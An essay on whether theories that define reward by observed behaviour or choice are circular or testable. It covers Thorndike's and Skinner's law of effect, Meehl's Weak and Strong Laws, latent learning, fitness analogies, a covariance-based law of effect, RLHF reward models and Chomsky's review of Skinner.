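# Can theories that define reward by what is selected or preferred be tested?

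## What does it mean to define reward by what is selected or preferred?

In theories of learning and choice, a reward is whatever makes an animal, a person or a computer program more likely to do one thing than another. Many of these theories identify rewards only by observing behaviour or choices. Psychologists see which events strengthen behaviour, economists see what people buy, and developers of AI systems ask people which of two answers they prefer. Since the 1940s critics have objected that no observation could contradict such a theory. If "reward" means whatever strengthens behaviour, then "rewards strengthen behaviour" is a tautology, true by the meaning of its words.

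A hungry rat in a box with a lever at first presses it a few times an hour, more or less by accident. The experimenter then sets the lever to deliver a food pellet at each press, and before long the rat is pressing several times a minute. A psychologist may explain that the rat presses more because food is a reinforcer. Asked how she knows that food is a reinforcer, she may answer that the rat presses more when food follows. Each answer is fine by itself, but together they are circular, because the only evidence that food is a reinforcer is the same increase in pressing that it is meant to explain.

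Circular explanations like this are often harmless. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection, because infections have other signs and a blood test could come back negative. The rat example does not yet include any other sign of reward.

### Thorndike's law and Skinner's definition

The generalisation in question is the law of effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in *Animal Intelligence* (1911) as one of two laws that together explain all learning. The other, the law of exercise, concerns repetition alone. Under the law of effect, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those that bring satisfaction immediately or soon afterwards become, "other things being equal", more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to occur when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection.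 The size of the change increases with the degree of satisfaction or discomfort.

Thorndike defined "satisfaction", which sounds like a feeling, by behavior that an observer can see. A satisfying state of affairs is "one which the animal does nothing to avoid", and which it often acts to attain and preserve. An annoying state is one that the animal commonly avoids and abandons. This definition doesn't mention learning, so an observer could watch a cat stay beside a bowl of fish, class the fish as a satisfier, and only afterwards find out whether the cat learns to open a box to reach it, which in principle it might not.

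Thorndike also rejected biological usefulness as a way to list satisfiers in advance. Food satisfies the hungry and sleep satisfies the tired, but overeating and alcohol also satisfy people, and many useful conditions annoy them. He thought only observation could identify satisfiers precisely. He guessed that a neurone keeps the connections that favour its own life processes. But he called the change at the synapse (the junction between neurones) that would strengthen a connection "undefined", so nobody in 1911 could have looked for it.

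B. F. Skinner, who founded the school called behaviour analysis through his work with rats and pigeons, left seeking and avoiding out of his definition of a reinforcer and kept only the strengthening of behaviour. In 1938 he defined a reinforcing stimulus "by its power to produce the resulting change". He saw no circularity in this, because some stimuli turn out to produce the change and others do not. Paul Meehl remarked in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) that Skinner had dismissed the whole problem in two sentences.

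In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner argued that the only way to tell whether an event reinforces a given organism under given conditions is a direct test. The experimenter observes how often a response occurs, then arranges for the event to follow that response and looks for a change in frequency. Skinner denied that anyone can identify reinforcers apart from their effects on a particular organism; an event that reinforces a horse, for example, may not reinforce a dog. People do guess correctly about one another's rewards, but only, he thought, because they have already made a crude survey of their own and are guessing about creatures like themselves.

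Skinner then repeated that there is "nothing circular about classifying events in terms of their effects", but conceded that it would be circular to go on to claim that an event strengthens behaviour "because it is reinforcing". So he agreed with his critics about the psychologist's first answer. On his own account, "the rat presses more because food is a reinforcer" explains nothing if the only evidence that food is a reinforcer is that the rat presses more.

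### A definition, a law and an explanation

Psychologists often accuse one another of circularity. Hahn (2011) examined a set of recent accusations in *The problem of circularity in evidence, argument, and explanation* to see whether circularity was the real fault in each. With reinforcement, part of the confusion comes from treating a definition, a law and the explanation of a single event as one claim. A criticism that is fair against one of them may not apply to the others.

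Suppose "reinforcer" means an event that makes a response more frequent when an experimenter arranges for it to follow that response. No experiment could refute this definition, because it is a decision about how to use a word, not a claim about rats. That is no objection to it, but it would be useless if it were circular or applied to every event. It isn't circular, because it doesn't use the word "reinforcer" to explain "reinforcer". It would apply to every event if someone could see lever pressing increase and then call whatever came next the reinforcer, since something always follows a response, such as a click, a shift of posture or the passing of a second. Skinner's direct test avoids this because the experimenter picks the event first, and many events picked this way make no difference. "Pellets reinforce lever pressing in this rat today" is therefore a factual claim that may be false.

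Under the law of effect, responses grow stronger when a reinforcer follows them. If we substitute Skinner's definition of a reinforcer, the law becomes the claim that responses grow more frequent when followed by events that make responses more frequent, which no experiment could contradict. This problem comes from combining the law with that definition, and researchers can avoid it in more than one way. They can return to Thorndike's definition, under which the law links what animals seek with what they learn. Or they can keep Skinner's definition but identify reinforcers on one occasion and apply the law on another, a solution Meehl worked out in detail. For example, if pellets strengthened lever pressing on Monday, they should also strengthen chain pulling on Tuesday, a prediction that could fail.

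The rise in this rat's pressing this afternoon could be explained by saying that pellets followed its presses, or by saying that pellets are reinforcing. The first explanation is a claim about a cause, and an experimenter can test it by connecting and disconnecting the magazine that delivers the pellets. Skinner described the equivalent procedure with pigeons in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, an article for *American Scientist*. When the key is wired to the food tray, a single presentation of food right after a peck raises the rate of pecking. When the magazine is disconnected again, the rate falls to its original level or below it. An experimenter who saw the same rise without ever connecting the magazine would have to look for another cause. The second explanation adds nothing to the first as long as this afternoon's pressing is the only evidence that pellets reinforce. It adds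 something once there is evidence from another day, another response or another measure, because this afternoon's rise is then an instance of something already known.

The same mistake occurs outside animal research. *On interpretation of the effects of noise on cognitive performance* (2015) defines an effect as the difference between two or more conditions, and an explanation as a theory of why that difference arises. An account that builds the theory into the definition is circular.

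Behaviour analysts disagree about how much reinforcement explains. *On the "Strength" of Behavior* (2020) describes a split among them over "response strength", the quantity that reinforcement supposedly raises. Some reject the concept because it has failed to predict or explain behaviour, while others regard it as necessary. In *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, De Haan and Simon (2024) argue that talk of strength encourages circular reasoning, among other mistakes. They find the same circularity in psychometrics, where researchers infer hidden traits from people's answers to tests.

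### Falsifiability, and the assumptions around a theory

Critics usually have in mind the standard of Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, who held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out at least one possible observation. A falsifiable theory can still be true. The textbook chapter *Falsification*, from CCCOnline, uses the claim that all crows are black, which a crow of another colour would refute, even if no such crow exists. The chapter contrasts this claim with astrology, whose predictions are typically so vague that any outcome can pass for a success. Statements that fail the criterion can still have value, as those of arithmetic do, but a law of learning that fails it gives no information about how animals learn.

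The criterion is hard to apply because hardly any theory can be tested on its own. Suppose the rat presses no more with the pellets than it did before. The experimenter need not give up the claim that food is a reinforcer. Perhaps the rat had just eaten, the pellets arrived too late, or the noise of the magazine frightened it. To predict from "food reinforces" that this rat will press more, she has to assume that none of these things is the case. Philosophers call such assumptions auxiliary assumptions, and she can save the theory from almost any result by giving one of them up.

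Both psychologists wrote such conditions into their claims. In Skinner's article food raises the pigeon's rate of pecking only "so long as the pigeon remains hungry". Thorndike spelled out what his "other things being equal" covers:

- How often and how vigorously the animal has made the response before. An indifferent response made often may win out over a satisfying one made rarely.
- How closely the satisfaction is tied to the response. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. The cat would learn the first fastest and would almost certainly never learn the fourth. It also learns less from a push of the nose if it was mainly busy clawing somewhere else.
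- How ready the response is to be connected with the situation at all, which Thorndike admitted is "harder to illustrate".

Some of these conditions are easier to defend than others. A clock can measure how long the door took to open. Readiness is more worrying, because if the only sign that a response was not ready is that satisfaction failed to strengthen it, no failure can count against the law. Hunger can be measured in hours since the last meal, which the experimenter knows before the session starts, but measuring it by how hard the rat will work for food makes the law circular again. Meehl saw no harm in rescuing a law with an extra hypothesis, provided that some other experiment could in principle confirm that hypothesis, and this seems the right standard.

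### Preferences, and reward models

Economists have a similar problem. A shopper takes apples when pears cost the same, and the economist records that she prefers apples. This is a revealed preference, one inferred from her choices rather than from what she reports or a separate measure of her satisfaction. If the economist then explains the purchase by the preference, the explanation has the same form as the psychologist's first answer about the rat. It also assumes that choosing a thing is the same as judging it better. The economist Amartya Sen questioned that assumption in 1973, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) raises his distinction between the two again for AI systems.

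In AI, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or, for a language model, of each response to each prompt. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase these numbers. Lambert and colleagues trace the word "reward" in this field back to Thorndike and Skinner. They note that before chatbots, most of the prominent work dealt with tasks that have a definite notion of success, such as winning a game or minimizing a machine's energy use. For these tasks, an engineer can write the reward function before training begins.

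Nobody knows how to write down a reward function for good answers to open questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets the rewards from people's judgments instead, and both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude depended on it. In the form that Lambert and colleagues described in 2023, a language model first writes two or more responses to the same prompt. *Raters*, who generally work from detailed instructions, mark which response is better, though a second model can do this in their place. The developers then train another network, the *reward model*, to give the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. This network is usually a language model modified to output a single number for a whole piece of text. The standard method assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores,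 which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the original language model so that its responses score higher.

With the rat and the shopper, the reward is inferred from the behaviour of the same individual whose behaviour it is supposed to explain. In RLHF, the raters' choices fix the scores and the language model's behaviour changes. "The model writes longer answers now because the reward model scores longer answers higher" is therefore not an empty explanation. The scores existed before the training, anyone with access could have looked them up, and the training could have failed to raise them. But "The raters picked the longer answer because it was more rewarding" is empty if their picks are the only evidence of what is rewarding. Lambert and colleagues call the network a "reward model" because it serves as a target for training, which does not make it an accurate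 picture of what people value.

We can ask the psychologist, the economist and the developer whether they have a measure of reward that is taken before or apart from the behaviour to be explained, and that could have turned out to be wrong. The measure can itself be behaviour, as long as it is not the behaviour being explained. Skinner insisted on the direct test, but he also described a measure that meets these conditions. We can record how long a person looks at each picture in an assortment, then use the times as a guide to which pictures will reinforce her other behaviour. If the picture she looked at longest then strengthens nothing else she does, the guide was wrong.

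## Is the law of effect true by definition?

Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, reviewed almost forty years of argument about Thorndike's law and gave the circularity objection its standard form. He argued that psychologists can usually find out whether something satisfies an animal only by running a learning experiment, so they cannot cite the satisfaction as the cause of the learning. He imagined a critic who reduces Thorndike's definition to "The animal does what it does because it does it", and admitted that this was probably not entirely fair.

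The charge that the law is true by definition wasn't fair, because Thorndike defined satisfiers by what animals seek out and keep, which an observer can record before any learning takes place. Postman had a better case against Thorndike's practice. In many of the later experiments, which mostly used people, the experimenter announced "Right" or "Wrong" after each response, sometimes with a small gain or loss of money. Thorndike and his associates assumed that "Right" satisfied their subjects and "Wrong" annoyed them. But the subjects were learning arbitrary connections, and they may have felt little either way and just used "Wrong" as a signal to guess something else.

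This assumption caused a problem for Thorndike's later view that punishment does not weaken a response. His group found that people repeated a response more often after a meaningless click than after "Wrong", which suggests that "Wrong" did weaken it. The group replied that the click was ambiguous, so the subjects could have treated it as a reward. Postman thought this reply came dangerously close to begging the question. It does, unless there is evidence besides the repetitions that the subjects took the click as a reward.

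By then Thorndike had also changed his account of how satisfiers work. He now held that they set off an "O.K. reaction", an unknown process in the neurones that strengthens whatever connections it reaches. It doesn't depend on pleasure and bears little relation to the satisfier's intensity. Under the 1911 law, at least, more satisfaction was supposed to strengthen a connection more, which an experiment could contradict. Nobody could measure the O.K. reaction, so psychologists could infer it only after the learning had happened, and Postman saw the same circularity in this account.

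Postman thought the law of effect was worth testing only if it kept its connection with pleasure or with the relief of a need. The learning theorist Clark Hull, for example, tied reinforcement to a reduction in a biological need, such as hunger. Such a law can guide research if someone measures the satisfaction separately. Without that connection, he wrote, the law is only the truism that what follows a response somehow influences later responses.

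### Meehl's Martian

Meehl agreed with Postman that nobody had shown the law of effect to explain all learning, but he did not think the law was circular. He distinguished circular definitions from circular proofs. A definition is circular if it explains a term using other terms that depend on it, which Skinner's definition of a reinforcer does not do. A proof is circular if it assumes what it is supposed to prove, and Meehl knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the law of effect that way. He added that psychologists on both sides were running experiments to confirm or refute the law, which would make no sense if it were true by definition. This last argument is weaker, since people can run experiments on a claim without noticing that nothing could refute it.

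Meehl admitted that the definition still makes people uncomfortable, because something follows every response, if only the feeling of the animal's own muscles, and a defender of the law could call it the reinforcer afterwards. He considered three ways to avoid this problem by defining reinforcers without mentioning learning, and rejected them all. A definition in terms of pleasure would leave out animals, who can't report it, and people's unconscious motives. A definition by physical properties would need a property that food, water, a mate and the switching off of a light all share, and finding one seemed very unlikely. Under Hull's theory, psychologists would have to say which events in the nervous system count as the reduction of a drive, and in 1950 they couldn't do this even for hunger. Meehl therefore went back to defining reinforcers by their effects on behaviour, and tried to show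 that this definition could still lead to a law with factual content.

He imagined a Martian scientist who has never felt a need or a satisfaction, watching a rat run a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian wonders whether something that happens after the turn is responsible, and lists the effects of a right turn. The rat twists its body to the right, gets closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, enters a wooden box with knots in the wood, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds.

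The Martian then varies these six consequences one by one with a series of rats. Changing any of the first five makes no difference, within wide limits. But the rats go wherever the seeds are, and if he removes the seeds without replacing them, no preference develops. On some days even a well-trained rat shows no preference and often hardly touches the seeds when it reaches them. The Martian investigates what happens to the rats between runs and finds that the time since their last meal best predicts when this happens.

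He can now state what Meehl called a situational law. If a rat has not eaten recently and sunflower seeds promptly follow its right turns in this maze, it will turn right more often. The law does not refer to pleasure, and it could have been false, as the corresponding law about the green wall is. Meehl then defined a reinforcer as any stimulus that has the same role as the seeds in a true law of this kind. This definition does not guarantee that reinforcers exist, just as defining "unicorn" does not guarantee that unicorns do.

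### The Weak Law and the Strong Law

So far the Martian knows only about right turns in one maze. When he tries other responses, he finds that the seeds also get hungry rats to pull chains, press levers, roll marbles and gnaw through paper. But the seeds can't teach a rat everything. A rat can't learn to respond to a difference it can't perceive, and some sequences seem too complicated for it. Meehl called a response *learnable* if experience of any sort can increase its strength, a definition that does not mention reinforcement. A trans-situational reinforcer strengthens every learnable response of the species.

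Meehl's *Weak Law of Effect* states that all reinforcers are trans-situational. This means that a stimulus that has strengthened one response will also strengthen all other learnable responses, though the law doesn't predict by how much. A stimulus that strengthened one response but not a second response already known to be learnable would refute the law. The second response must be shown to be learnable beforehand, because otherwise a defender of the law could declare any response the stimulus failed to strengthen unlearnable.

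Meehl did allow an exception. He thought it would be next to impossible to use food to teach a very hungry cat to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room and drop it in a box. The cat can learn to carry things, but it will eat the liver before it can earn the reward. This exception is acceptable because anyone can see the cat eating. It would be much less acceptable if the only evidence for a competing response were that the reinforcer had failed. Thorndike's "readiness" had the same problem. Meehl was not worried that the Weak Law might sometimes fail, since psychologists could list the exceptions and try to generalise about them. Later experiments did find exceptions.

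Meehl's *Strong Law of Effect* goes further and holds that every learned increase in the strength of a response requires a trans-situational reinforcer. Meehl called this a "rash inductive leap" and described two ways it could be false. Experimenters might find a case of learning in which they could not show that any trans-situational reinforcer was present. Or they might remove the reinforcer and find that the same learning still occurred in the same setting. "He learned because he was reinforced" then means more than "he learned because he learned". It means that the response was followed by a stimulus known to strengthen responses in that species, and that he would not have learned without it.

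Some later defenders of the law of effect argued that trans-situationality has little to do with circularity. They seem to be right, and Meehl's own argument supports them, because even a situational law about one response in one maze can be false. The Weak Law instead helps with explanation, by letting psychologists use evidence from other responses. A critic who finds it empty to explain a single case by a general law would be objecting to a great deal of science. If we say that a door keeps closing because there is a spring on the other side, we are relying on a general law about springs, and Meehl didn't think anybody would call that circular.

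### Latent learning

The best-known evidence against the Strong Law came from an experiment Hugh Blodgett published in 1929. He ran three groups of hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day. The control group found food at the end of the maze every day. For the first six days, the second group found no food there and ate in their home cages some time after each run. From the seventh day on, they found food in the maze every day. Blodgett treated the third group the same way, except that they found food from the third day on.

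In Edward Tolman's 1948 account of the results, the control rats made fewer errors each day. The other two groups improved little until they first found food, but their errors dropped sharply on the days right after. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the maze all along and had not shown it because they had no reason to hurry to the end. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

Meehl pointed out that this result doesn't refute the Strong Law, even though it looks like a clear refutation. The big drop in errors does come after a reinforcement. He admitted that as long as the law doesn't specify how much learning a reinforcer produces or how quickly, it would be difficult to design an experiment that could refute it.

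The first one or two meals in the maze helped rats that had already explored it for days much more than they helped the control rats, so the runs without food must have contributed something. A defender of the Strong Law therefore has to find a reinforcer in those runs, and Meehl sketched a way to do this. A weak reinforcer may have been at work from the start, which could explain the small improvement before the food arrived. The defender could then assume that a response that has grown a little under a weak reinforcer will grow faster than usual under a strong one.

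This rescue is legitimate if someone looks for the weak reinforcer and tests it elsewhere. If rats find it mildly rewarding to be lifted out of the maze, for example, then being lifted out of a box should also strengthen lever pressing. The extra assumption about faster growth is testable too. An experimenter could give one group tiny rewards for six days before switching to large ones, and see whether those rats improve faster than rats who had no tiny rewards. If both tests failed and no other reinforcer was found, continuing to insist on a hidden one would turn the Strong Law into a tautology. Blodgett's experiment did by itself refute the assumption that a reinforcer has its whole effect at once, which Meehl found implicit in the reinforcement theory of the time.

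### Force and acceleration

Meehl compared the law of effect with Newton's second law, which states that force equals mass times acceleration. If we have no other way to define force, then the statement that forces accelerate masses is true by definition, but physicists don't regard mechanics as empty for that reason.

Meehl followed the physicist Ernst Mach, who had tried to separate the definitions in mechanics from the facts. Two bodies that act on each other accelerate in opposite directions. Mach defined the ratio of their masses as the inverse of the ratio of these accelerations, so a body that accelerates half as much as the other has twice its mass. He then defined force as mass times acceleration. But two bodies show the same mass ratio whether they attract each other electrically, magnetically or in some other way. This is a fact that could have been otherwise, and it makes mass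 a useful concept.

The Weak Law plays a similar role for reinforcers. Once we have seen sunflower seeds increase right turns, they reinforce right turns by definition, but it is an empirical fact that they also reinforce chain pulling. Physicists have discovered kinds of force that nobody could have deduced from F = ma, such as the force of an electric current on a compass needle. Meehl expected psychologists to discover new reinforcers similarly. He mentioned preliminary experiments by Wilse Webb in which the click of an empty food magazine was reinforcing for animals that had never had a chance to associate it with food.

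The comparison is less helpful to the Strong Law. Meehl imagined a physicist at a séance who sees glasses leap off a table. If the physicist became convinced that this was genuine, he would assume that an unknown force was at work rather than conclude that the glasses had accelerated without one. No acceleration could therefore refute F = ma. If psychologists likewise assumed an unknown reinforcer behind every case of learning, nothing could refute their law either. Meehl's Strong Law avoids this only because it requires a reinforcer that demonstrably works on other responses.

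Meehl applied this requirement to an extreme case. If rats turned right more and more often, however the consequences were changed, he would reluctantly consider the idea that turning right reinforces itself. An experimenter could test this by blocking the bodily sensations of turning to see if the rats stop learning. She could also produce the same sensations artificially each time a rat lifts its paw, to see if they strengthen paw lifting. The idea therefore makes predictions, though either experiment would be hard to carry out.

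Physicists can also use the law of gravity to calculate the force between two objects from their masses and the distance between them, before anything has moved. Psychologists in 1950 had no comparable way to identify reinforcers in advance. They had long lists of what works for which species, and some generalisations from the lists, such as that non-toxic substances containing sugar reinforce animals from rats to humans. Meehl acknowledged that psychologists were worse off than other scientists here, because species, individuals and their histories differ. He thought it irrational to demand a definition that identifies the reinforcers of a species before anyone has studied it. That seems fair for a new species, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a predictive rule for species that psychologists have studied for decades, such as rats.

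Paniagua (1985), in *The Relational Definition of Reinforcement*, drew a different conclusion from the comparison with physics. He rejected attempts to show that Skinner's definition is not circular, including the argument that a testable definition can't be circular. In his view, the definition is circular because it defines one thing by its relation to another, and all such relational definitions are tautological. He thought this should be accepted, since economics, genetics, geometry and physics have relational definitions too.

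"Parent" is a relational term, for example. Parents have children by definition, but it takes evidence to show that a particular man is a parent. Likewise, reinforcers strengthen behaviour by definition, but it takes evidence to show that pellets reinforce a particular rat. So Paniagua seems right that the definition is harmless, but he concedes too much in calling it circular. Every definition makes some sentence true by the meaning of its words, and neither Meehl nor a logician would call a definition circular for that reason.

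### Fitness and survival

Evolutionary biology has had a similar argument over the phrase "survival of the fittest". If the fittest organisms are simply those that survive and reproduce, the phrase means that the survivors survive. Karl Popper made this criticism in his autobiography in the 1970s, calling Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme" rather than a testable theory. He retracted it in a lecture published in 1978, arguing that the theory of natural selection can be stated in a form that is far from tautological, is testable, and turns out to have exceptions. Meehl's Weak Law is much the same, in that it can be tested and has exceptions.

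Susan Mills and John Beatty gave a fuller answer in 1979. They argued that fitness is a *propensity*, an organism's tendency to leave a certain number of offspring in a certain environment, rather than the number it actually leaves. If lightning kills one of two identical twins who live in the same place, and the other goes on to have several children, defining fitness as actual reproductive success would make the survivor fitter. On the propensity account, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky. The fitter organism will then probably leave more offspring in any given case, but this isn't true by definition.

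We can treat reinforcers in the same way. Food pellets have a tendency to strengthen a hungry rat's responses even while they are in the bag, and a single failure, say because a noise frightened the rat, doesn't show that they lack it. This answers the crude version of the charge, but we still need a way to measure which things have the tendency. Biologists can often estimate an organism's fitness from its traits before they count its offspring. For example, they can predict that birds will have more trouble finding a dark moth than a pale one on dark bark. If psychologists can estimate the reinforcing tendency of pellets only by counting lever presses, then "propensity" is a new name for what they have already counted.

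Some behaviour analysts consider the link between fitness and reinforcement more than an analogy. Skinner argued in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that natural selection, the conditioning of individual animals and the evolution of cultures all involve the same kind of causation, in which consequences select among existing variations. Natural selection selects among inherited traits, and reinforcement selects among an animal's behaviours.

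If this is right, the law of effect can only be half of a theory of learning, because behaviour has to occur before it can be selected. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) had made this point ten years earlier, after repeating Skinner's experiment on "superstition" in pigeons. Food arrived at intervals regardless of what the bird did, and Skinner thought that it strengthened whatever the bird happened to be doing at the time. Staddon and Simmelhag found that the behaviour was more orderly than this. Some activities occurred just after each delivery of food, and a different response developed towards the end of the interval and continued until the next delivery. They concluded that psychologists need principles of variation, which describe the behaviour that a situation produces before reinforcement, as well as principles of reinforcement, which describe how some of this behaviour is eliminated.

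Natural selection may also help to explain why some events are reinforcers. Postman traced this idea to the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer, who supposed that evolution had produced a correlation between what is pleasant and what is beneficial. Animals that learned to repeat whatever got them food presumably left more descendants than animals that didn't. We could therefore try to identify reinforcers without relying on the learning experiment, by looking for events that have helped members of the species to survive and reproduce. Thorndike had already seen a difficulty, since alcohol satisfies people without doing them any good. A defender of the evolutionary account might answer that the smell of alcohol led our ancestors to ripe fruit. This hypothesis is reasonable if there is evidence about the ancestors, but circular if the only evidence is that people drink.

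### A law that begins with an identity

Borgstede and Luque (2021), in *The Covariance Based Law of Effect*, expressed the comparison with evolution mathematically. They built on the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. The equation divides any change in the average of a trait, such as body size, into two parts. One part is the covariance between the trait and fitness, which is positive if larger animals tend to contribute more to the next generation. The other part contains every other source of change. The equation holds for any population because it is an identity, meaning it is true by arithmetic.

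To apply it to learning, we look at one animal over many repetitions of the same situation instead of looking at many animals. Fitness does not vary from one session to the next in the life of a single pigeon, so a *fitness predictor* takes its place. Food is one example, since it raises the chance of survival. The covariance-based law of effect then reads:

Δb = β · Cov(b, p) + δ

Here b is the amount of some behaviour, such as pecks per minute, and Δb is the change in its average. The fitness predictor p is, for example, the amount of food obtained. Cov(b, p) is positive if the bird gets more food in sessions when it pecks more. The slope β is how strongly fitness depends on p, and δ is the change left after subtracting the selection term from the total.

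Suppose that a pigeon's average rate of pecking goes up by 10 pecks a minute and the selection term is 7. Then δ is the difference, 3. If the rate had gone down by 10 with the same selection term, δ would have been −17, and the equation would still have held. In *Model-based estimates for operant selection*, Borgstede and Anselme (2024) write that the law itself cannot be tested, and that it specifies what "selection" means so that others can build testable models with it. Like Meehl, they compare it with F = ma.

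To get a prediction from the equation, we have to add at least three things. We need to choose the fitness predictor in advance and have some idea of its slope. We need a feedback function, which gives the amount of food obtained at each rate of pecking. And we need an assumption about δ, for instance that nothing else changes the behaviour during the experiment. For example, one schedule might deliver food after every twentieth peck, while another makes food available once a minute however fast the pigeon pecks. Pecking faster brings much more food on the first schedule and hardly any more on the second. If δ is negligible, selection should increase the rate of pecking more on the first schedule, and an experiment with pigeons could show that this prediction is false.

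Borgstede and Luque built a model like this for choice. An animal that can work on two options often divides its responses between them in about the same proportion as the rewards it gets from them, which psychologists call matching. Experimenters often add a changeover delay, a short period after each switch when no reward is available, and this affects how closely the animals match. Borgstede and Luque derived an explanation of that effect from their model. Whether such an explanation succeeds or fails, the result is evidence about the particular model. After a failure, they could keep the general law and change one of the added assumptions, as a physicist would.

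Borgstede and Anselme used the framework for a different purpose, to measure how much of a change in behaviour is due to selection. They studied nine pigeons searching for food on a board with 60 holes. Every hole in one half of the board held food, the other half held none, and coloured panels marked the two halves. They compared how the birds divided their time, how fast they pecked and how often they succeeded in the first and last days of training. They then calculated what a bird would have done if its food intake had stayed the same, and subtracted this from what it actually did. For example, if a bird earned three items a minute at first and five later, they would calculate the behaviour expected at three items a minute under the later conditions. The difference is their estimate of selection. This estimate is valid only if the framework is correct, so the method measures reinforcement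 without testing whether reinforcement caused the change.

The approach also depends on the slope β, which is hard to measure. Borgstede notes in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value* that biologists have no generally accepted way to measure fitness, and that food's effect on fitness varies with the environment and the species' life cycle. If researchers instead estimate β from how much the behaviour changes, they are again inferring a reinforcer's power from the learning it is supposed to explain. An evolutionary definition gives reinforcers a meaning outside the experiment, but for most reinforcers nobody has yet measured β independently.

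### A rule for changing behaviour

Skinner held that the law of effect specifies a procedure for changing how probable a response is, and so doesn't make the kind of claim that needs defending. *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950) describes a classroom demonstration in which the teacher gives a pigeon food whenever it raises its head above a certain mark, and keeps moving the mark up. Within minutes the pigeon is walking around with its head as high as it can hold it. Skinner thought that anyone who has seen this knows that the law of effect "is no theory". In his view, theories come in when people try to explain why the procedure works, for example by saying that food is pleasant or reduces tension.

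A procedure can't be a tautology, so this answers the charge. But to follow the procedure, the teacher has to use a reinforcer, and if a reinforcer is whatever works, this is like being told to open a lock with a key that opens it. The advice becomes useful when the teacher already knows which events reinforce. Skinner knew that food, water and certain other events would work on hungry or thirsty pigeons. His knowledge consisted of the kind of situational and trans-situational laws that Meehl wrote down in the same year, and those laws can be false.

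Burgess and Akers (1966), in *Are Operant Principles Tautological?*, tried to set out this knowledge more systematically. They were developing a theory of criminal behaviour from Skinner's principles, so they needed the principles to have content. They thought the tautology came only from how people had stated the principles, and they proposed a set of general and derived propositions, none of which is true by definition. As Meehl also concluded, whether a statement of the law is empty depends on how it is formulated, and careful formulations were available by 1950.

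A careful formulation helps little, though, if psychologists don't stick to it when they explain particular cases. Outside the laboratory nobody has arranged the consequences, so a psychologist explaining why a man hums to himself or argues with his neighbour often has to look for the reinforcer afterwards. Borgstede thinks the law of effect becomes a tautology when psychologists apply it this way. Noam Chomsky made the same accusation in 1959 about Skinner's attempt to explain human language.

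## What did Chomsky's review of Skinner establish?

In 1934 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead challenged Skinner to explain how people can talk about things that are not present, as in "No black scorpion is falling upon this table." Skinner started an outline that night and published the finished theory as *Verbal Behavior* in 1957. The book explains what people say in the terms he had used for rats and pigeons, such as stimulus, response, deprivation and reinforcement. It contains no experiments. Skinner had some data on speech but left them out because he could find no experiments for most of his analysis.

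Two years later, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959) that Skinner faced a dilemma. Skinner's terms have fairly clear meanings in the laboratory. If we keep those meanings, the book covers almost nothing that people say. If we loosen them, the book is no more scientific than ordinary talk about what people mean and want.

### The argument about reinforcement

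The part of the review that deals with reinforcement goes roughly as follows:

1. Skinner's 1938 definition of a reinforcing stimulus is fine for studying schedules of reinforcement, the rules that settle which responses earn food. The experimenter has already chosen the food and wants to know what difference the schedule makes.
2. Outside the laboratory nobody has chosen the reinforcer. The definition is then useless unless someone can say which stimuli reinforce, and under what conditions.
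3. Given that definition, Skinner's law of effect is a tautology, so the claim that reinforcement is *sufficient* for learning has no content.
4. The claim that reinforcement is *necessary* for learning could have content, depending on what counts as a reinforcer. Skinner did make this claim about language. He held that children learn to speak through selective reinforcement, and that adults go on speaking as they do only while reinforcement continues.
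5. In *Verbal Behavior*, there is no limit to what can count as a reinforcer.
6. The claim that speech requires reinforcement is therefore empty too.

If a psychologist counts only food, drink and praise as reinforcers, a child who learns a new word from television without receiving any of them would refute the claim that learning requires reinforcement. If the psychologist can then count the satisfaction of saying the word as a reinforcer, the child is no longer a counterexample, and it is hard to see what observation could refute the claim.

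Chomsky spent little time on the tautology, and remarked in a footnote that people had often noticed it. He was right about the law and definition he quoted, but his point doesn't apply to Meehl's Weak Law, which uses a reinforcer's effect on one response to predict its effect on others. This objection doesn't affect the rest of his argument, which depends on how Skinner used the word "reinforcement" in the book.

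### Reinforcers that are absent or imaginary

Chomsky collected dozens of Skinner's examples of reinforcement, including some in which people reinforce themselves. A man talks to himself because it reinforces him, and a child who imitates aeroplanes and streetcars is automatically reinforced by making the right sounds. Skinner described thinking as behaviour that "automatically affects the behaver and is reinforcing because it does so". Chomsky remarked that, by this standard, cutting one's finger should be reinforcing, and an example of thinking.

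In other examples, the reinforcement happens when the speaker is absent or dead. The effects of an artist's work on other people reinforce the artist. A writer's words may reach thousands of readers over several centuries, so Skinner thought the writer's "net reinforcement may be great" even if little of it comes soon.

Some of Skinner's reinforcers don't exist. He thought people find it reinforcing to describe pleasant things that haven't happened, to "hear" their own names when nobody has said them, and to hear words in a baby's babbling. He also thought that bringing someone bad news, or publishing a result that upsets a rival's theory, can be reinforcing. A listener can reinforce a speaker by talking, or by keeping quiet and paying attention.

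Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way to say that X wants Y, likes Y or wishes that Y were the case. If we say that a woman plays the music she likes because she finds it reinforcing, we have only repeated that she likes it. He thought Skinner's word was worse than the ordinary ones because it doesn't distinguish between wanting, liking and wishing.

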